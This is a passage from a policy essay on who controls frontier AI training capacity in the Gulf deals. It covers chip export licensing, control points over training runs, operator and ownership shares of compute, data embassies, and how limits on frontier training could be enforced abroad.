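Gambella's residents and the American public have had very different ways of finding out what their governments agreed to. American journalists uncovered Aryam's stake, members of Congress demanded explanations, and a Circle shareholder could sue the president. Most of the money for overseas data centers goes to countries with protections similar to those in the United States.

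Those protections worked slowly in this case. The stake stayed secret for more than a year, while Washington agreed to the Abu Dhabi campus and approved G42's first large chip purchase. Publicity also did not stop the July 2026 decision to move the UAE into the same export category as close American allies. Lawmakers complained in a letter that the department had offered no evidence that chips were less likely to reach others (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026).

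Chip exports are a weak point even in a strong state like the United States. A foreign investor there has little reason to bribe a judge or a land registrar, because its property is already fairly secure. But the courts can't give it an export licence, and the people who control licences may own companies in which it can legally invest. A few officials can change the export rules without the usual public notice, and the main criminal law on conflicts of interest doesn't apply to the president, who may keep a business while in office.

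Hellman and his colleagues found a different pattern, in which firms paid for protection that a weak state failed to provide. In the United States, the temptation to buy influence is greatest where the government is strong enough to withhold something that nobody else can supply. Good institutions therefore probably leave fewer decisions for an investor to buy, but those that remain can be extremely valuable.

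Private influence also gives an investor only temporary security. If the World Liberty investment did help the UAE, the benefit depends largely on one family's hold on office. G42's exemption from chip licences expires in April 2027, three months after the new Congress meets. The president who takes office in January 2029 may see the stake as a reason to be tougher on Abu Dhabi.

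## Who controls frontier training capacity

In the Gulf deals, several companies and governments can stop a frontier training run, but very few can direct one. A developer needs chips, a building, electricity, engineers and legal permission, and these usually come from different parties. The officials who license chip exports, for example, can block chip shipments to a new AI data center, but they can't choose what runs on the chips that have already arrived.

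### The points of control

| Point of control | Who usually holds it | What they can do to a training run | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | US government, chip companies | Prevent it from starting | At once for new chips; years for installed ones |
| Site and power | Host government, utility, building owner | Stop it | Minutes |
| Ownership | Shareholders | Replace managers, choose future tenants | Weeks or months |
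| Operation | Data-center or cloud company | Suspend the customer; see how many chips are busy | Minutes or hours |
| Tenancy | AI developer | Start, stop, inspect or redirect it | Minutes |
| Jurisdiction | Host government and the companies' home governments | Order any company above to stop it or open its records | Days |
| Model weights | Developer, or anyone with a copy | Continue the training elsewhere | Under an hour to copy; longer to find chips |

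The US government has the most control over chips before a cluster is built. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) examined data centers outside the United States and found American-designed chips in every AI project that had published its chip details. An export ban has little effect on a cluster already running until its chips age and fail. It also doesn't let officials see what work the chips are doing unless the export licence requires that access or the owner offers it, as G42 has with its tracking system.

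Whoever controls the electricity can stop a training run almost immediately if the backup generators are also off. The developer may lose only hours of work, because training software regularly saves the model's state and can resume from it on another cluster. An electricity meter shows that the chips are busy but not what they are computing. In the UAE, officials can order state-owned utilities to prioritize AI projects, according to Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. Officials could presumably also order the utilities to give AI projects the lowest priority. They might have reason to, since the full Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

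Owners, who act through boards and within leases, are slower than operators. Some operators are cloud companies, which run the chips and so can suspend accounts and keep records of use. Others run only the building and control its doors, cooling and power. In shared buildings, where several tenants bring their own servers, the landlord may know little about the computing done there. Such buildings hold about a fifth of the world's computing capacity, according to *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026).

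Usually only the developer can redirect a training run to a new purpose, because that means changing its code and data. A government that sent soldiers into a data center could stop the training within minutes, but it would need the developer's engineers, or equally skilled ones, to continue it.

Governments can claim authority over a data center because it stands on their territory or one of their companies runs it. American authority over companies can take effect within days. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. As described,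 the order made no exception for foreign shareholders such as MGX. It concerned finished models, but an order to halt training could reach a developer just as fast.

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are easy to move. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under half an hour. Once the weights have been copied, shutting down the original site doesn't prevent whoever has the copy from using it, and no government can be sure of recovering every copy.

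### National shares of AI compute

In 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the world's advanced AI compute, China 14% and the European Union less than 5%, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. All other countries, including the Gulf states, Britain and Japan, shared the remaining little over 6%. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that two countries control about 90% of frontier compute, which is close to the combined American and Chinese share of about 89%.

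These national shares are based on where the machines are located. The American company Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, and some of it is outside the United States. A country's total can therefore include foreign-owned machines that run foreign companies' models.

All these figures are already old for such a fast-growing industry. The largest American technology companies alone expected to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. The figures also depend on what companies and governments disclose, so they probably omit secret clusters, especially in China.

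### Who operates data centers outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how often a data center in one country is operated by a company from another. They asked an AI search tool the same question about each of 193 countries, checked the results by hand and ended with 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided its cloud service.

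They weighted each project by its reported investment, as a rough measure of its compute. The projects came to $360 billion in all.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects' value |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Local, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| From another country | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

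American companies run the biggest projects, so their share is much larger by value than by number. They account for about 75% of the value of projects with a known operator, and their share of the total value would rise to about 75% if the projects with no known operator resembled the others.

Richardson and colleagues then estimated how much of the world's computing capacity the US government could reach through the law. They started with an industry estimate that 54% lies in the United States and added the American-operated share of the rest:

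0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

The 54% covers cloud companies' large data centers, whatever they compute. The share for AI alone is probably higher. The United States has 75% of AI compute and China has 14%. Applying the 56% for AI projects to the remaining 11% and adding the American share gives about 81%. Washington might have legal grounds to reach that much, but whether it could enforce an order abroad would also depend on the operator and the host government.

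The search for data used the term "sovereign compute projects", so it probably favored projects that governments promote. Projects in China are underreported. The paper's figure of 53% for foreign operators' share of value appears to include Chinese companies working in China. Without them, the share calculated from the paper's table is about 49%.

The dataset's largest gap is that collection ended in autumn 2024, before the main Gulf deals. One new campus can change the totals. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, puts the Abu Dhabi project at $30 billion. Adding that sum to the dataset under an American operator would raise the American share of value from 48% to 52%, while adding it under an Emirati operator would lower the share to 44%.

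### Counting Aligned and Stargate UAE

Two of the largest deals show how much a country's total depends on whether capacity is counted by location, owner or operator. Most of Aligned's 6.4 gigawatts of running and planned capacity is in the United States. G42's one-gigawatt Stargate UAE is in Abu Dhabi, but in 2025 the partners named OpenAI and Oracle as its operators.

| Counted by | United States | UAE |
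|---|---|---|
| Location | Up to 6.4 GW | 1 GW |
| Largest owner | 0 | 7.4 GW |
| Operator | 7.4 GW | 0 |
| Chip designer | 7.4 GW | 0 |

The UAE's total ranges from zero to 7.4 gigawatts, depending on how capacity is counted. The location row slightly overstates the American total because it includes Aligned's Latin American sites, whose capacity the company doesn't report separately. The ownership row assigns all of Aligned's capacity to MGX, reportedly its largest shareholder. If MGX held 40%, for example, a proportional count would give the UAE about 3.6 gigawatts. The last row assumes that Aligned's tenants use American-designed chips. If capacity were counted by where the chips are made, most of it would belong to Taiwan.

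These totals also include both built and planned capacity. In December 2026, builders finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus (Nagraj, 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*). The site was only entering its testing phase, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Its confirmed running capacity was therefore still zero, although the 200 megawatts were close to opening. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, had reached a similar size a year earlier. Aligned doesn't publish how much of its 6.4 gigawatts is running.

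The smaller entry may matter more for frontier training. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that a 100-megawatt data center is no longer large enough to train a frontier model, and Aligned's campuses average only about 125 megawatts. One gigawatt at a single site would be far larger, but the UAE may split that capacity across several sites. According to Stan, the revised plan would use smaller, hardened sites spread over a wider area, though G42 says construction is going ahead as planned.

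The two deals also divide control differently. Abu Dhabi partly owns Aligned's American sites, but American companies and the US government control nearly everything else there. At the Abu Dhabi site, the Emirati side owns the facility and controls its electricity, and Emirati courts have jurisdiction. The US government controls the chip supply, and OpenAI decides what to train. Either government could stop a training run in Abu Dhabi but would struggle to take it over.

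### Data embassies

A data embassy is a site in one country where another country's law applies. Estonia set up the best-known one in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement to keep backup copies of government records in case of an attack at home. Luxembourg's police may not enter without Estonia's permission. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would let foreign governments and companies keep data in the kingdom under their own legal systems.

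Such an arrangement would address one objection to training American models in the Gulf, because the host could no longer use its own courts to demand the weights or inspect the work. If American law applied, American inspectors would also have easier access.

Under an agreement between governments, the host would still control the roads and power lines, a drone would do the same damage, and the site would need the same American chips. A host that wanted the machines badly enough could still break the agreement, though it would be breaking a promise to a government as well as a company.

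Estonia's arrangement protects stored records, which a country can copy to several places. A training cluster is far more valuable and much harder to replace, so a host has more to gain from breaking the agreement. Abu Dhabi could ask for a data embassy in Texas to protect its access to computing there. Washington would have to give up some of its authority, and a promise limited to data wouldn't stop the US government from freezing MGX's shares.

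### Arguments for and against training abroad

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) sets out four dangers for the United States. Spies could steal weights or chips, the host country's law could force companies to hand over data, American developers could come to depend on the host, and an enemy could destroy the site. Its focus is which work should go to which country and on what conditions, and it does not conclude that foreign sites are unacceptable. The charitable arm of Google, the largest single owner of AI compute, helps fund the project.

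*Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, recommends keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies while supplying less advanced capacity to other partners. It supports data centers in the Gulf if safeguards prevent the UAE and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also favor working with the Gulf but warn against relying on it. They want democracies to pool their land, power and money in a loose coalition.

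Gulf governments describe the same projects as a way to become AI producers. EconoTimes reported that G42's chief executive has presented AI services as a future Emirati export. Jesse Marks argues in AGSI's *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI* that Gulf states should also invest in European companies and data centers. Those companies could become customers for Gulf sites, and the European assets would keep earning money if a war closed the sites at home. In September 2026 the UAE announced a €40 billion package for Germany that includes about one gigawatt of new data centers. These may take a while to build, because Germany was the slowest to build among the ten countries Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared.

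Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, offer a more formal case for partial autonomy. In their model, a government chooses a level of openness to foreign technology, *O*, between 0 and 1. Openness brings benefits of *g* ln(1 + *kO*), which grow more slowly as *O* rises, and a cost of exposure, *pO*, which grows steadily. The best level is where the next bit of openness costs as much as it brings:

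*O* = (1 − α)*g* / (λ*p*) − 1/*k*

Here α is the weight the government puts on sovereignty and λ is its aversion to risk. For Saudi Arabia and the UAE, Singh and Sengupta recommend a middle level of openness with safeguards. The formula helps show the trade-off, but its steady penalty is a poor description of a sudden cutoff. In June 2026, users of Anthropic's models lost all access at once. A state that expected such an event would want a working backup at home more than slightly less openness.

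Woodward and Rogoyski think most governments can control where they run finished models and who uses them, but can't keep pace with the leaders in training new ones. Gulf states have the money, but American suppliers could still refuse to sell them the chips.

Some of these disagreements concern facts, and evidence could settle them:

- **Room in America.** In late 2024, Transformer, a news site about AI, cited a forecast that AI data centers worldwide would need 130 more gigawatts by 2030, while American power generation would grow by only 30. Yet the United States still builds almost as fast as the UAE. Before the Iran war, the average project took 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States and 22 in the UAE, by Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate.
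- **Room in the Gulf.** Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect AI to use more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. Running all year, that would take about 876 terawatt-hours, slightly more than the six Gulf monarchies generated in 2023. The Gulf can host some very large sites but not most of the world's AI.
- **Theft.** Researchers told Transformer that weights would be much harder to protect abroad, partly because American agencies have less power to investigate there. Shah and Feldman add that a technician in a shared building could tamper with a neighbor's machines. None of them cites a case of stolen weights from a Gulf site, and an employee can also steal from a site in Virginia.
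- **The number of chips.** CNAS treated the reported 500,000 chips a year as part of the UAE's 2025 deal. Washington's first approval was far smaller, so the danger that the Gulf would overtake the United States was more distant than it looked.

Brookings fears that the United States will come to depend on Gulf hosts, while the sceptics expect the Gulf to depend on American suppliers. Both could be right at different times. Abu Dhabi depends on Washington while its data halls are empty. If OpenAI later did much of its work there, closing the site would hurt OpenAI too. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that even a country with a single-digit share of world compute could do real harm by credibly threatening to take that share offline.

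### Algorithms and the value of a large site

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in AI capabilities. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that some used far fewer, according to the Chinese-language 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

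A training run of 10²⁶ operations no longer needs a gigawatt of power. One of Nvidia's B200 chips can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training achieves 40% of that, each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the run takes 10²⁶ ÷ (number of chips × 10¹⁵) seconds. The table assumes similar chips at every site and two kilowatts of power per chip.

| Site or allocation | Chips | Days for 10²⁶ operations |
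|---|---|---|
| Core42's 20-megawatt tenancy in Minneapolis | 10,000 | 116 |
| G42's first American approval | 35,000 | 33 |
| An average Aligned campus, 125 megawatts | 62,500 | 19 |
| First phase of Stargate UAE, 200 megawatts | 100,000 | 12 |
| Complete Stargate UAE, 1 gigawatt | 500,000 | 2 |

Faults and slow connections would lengthen these ideal training times. But the times suggest that one very large site is less decisive than its size implies. They also strengthen the case for dispersed capacity. An average Aligned campus could handle such a run if a tenant filled it with the right chips, and the UAE would lose less by splitting up its campus.

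A large site is still useful because developers run many experiments before the final training run and need compute to serve customers afterwards. The statement also covers only most of Anthropic's models, which may not include the best. A commenter replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that it was consistent with the Mythos and Fable models using more than 10²⁶. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the rivals' models may need more too.

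Better algorithms can make scale more valuable. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small training runs but much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique barely improves efficiency in a run of 10²⁰ operations but quadruples it in a run of 10²⁵.

Algorithms matter to Gulf investors mainly because the developers own them. CNAS cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years, but only for someone who knows the new methods. MGX can profit from Anthropic's methods as a shareholder but has no right to use them. An Emirati laboratory without those methods would need a larger site than Anthropic to train an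 equally good model.

### Enforcing limits on frontier development

In 2026, leading AI developers began to propose limits on their own progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree on thresholds based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a newly trained model predicts text. Kaplan explains that they would cross each threshold only after improving their ability to monitor AI. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and has begun to report how it divides its compute, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a law that would let the US government block risky training.

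A limit of this kind applies to the developer, so an American company could not escape it by moving abroad. OpenAI would have to report the same loss from Abu Dhabi as from Texas. Checking the report would be harder in Abu Dhabi, because evaluators would need Emirati permission to see the machines. American operators could help by keeping records and suspending customers who broke the rules, as Richardson and colleagues suggest. American inspectors need no foreign government's consent to enter the data centers MGX has bought in the United States.

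Foreign developers on foreign sites are a larger gap in American control. Mistral has reserved up to 200 megawatts at Fouju, and the full amount would be enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. Washington could not directly order Mistral to stop under American law. It could threaten to withhold the company's next chips, but the run would finish long before that had any effect, so France would have to enforce the limit.

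International agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters assume, as backslashN points out, that nobody can train a dangerous model on clusters too small for inspectors to monitor. If algorithms keep improving, smaller and smaller clusters will be able to train one. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulation start at 10²⁵ operations, but about 1,000 modern chips could do that many in four months. They would draw only two megawatts and could fit in an ordinary data center.

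Governments can set their thresholds lower. The American rule of November 2026 on Chinese customers starts at roughly 760 of the older H100 chips. At the same 40% efficiency, that many chips would take about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations and one year to perform 10²⁵. Under such a rule, inspectors would have to watch many more buildings than a few giant campuses, so the cooperation of operators and host governments would matter more.

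Gulf computing capacity would weaken a limit on AI training most if the limit applied only inside the United States, because developers would then have a reason to move their largest runs to Abu Dhabi. The US government could remove that reason by writing the same limit into its chip licences, but it would have to do so before the chips ship. The July 2026 rule already lets G42 and OpenAI import chips into the UAE without a licence.
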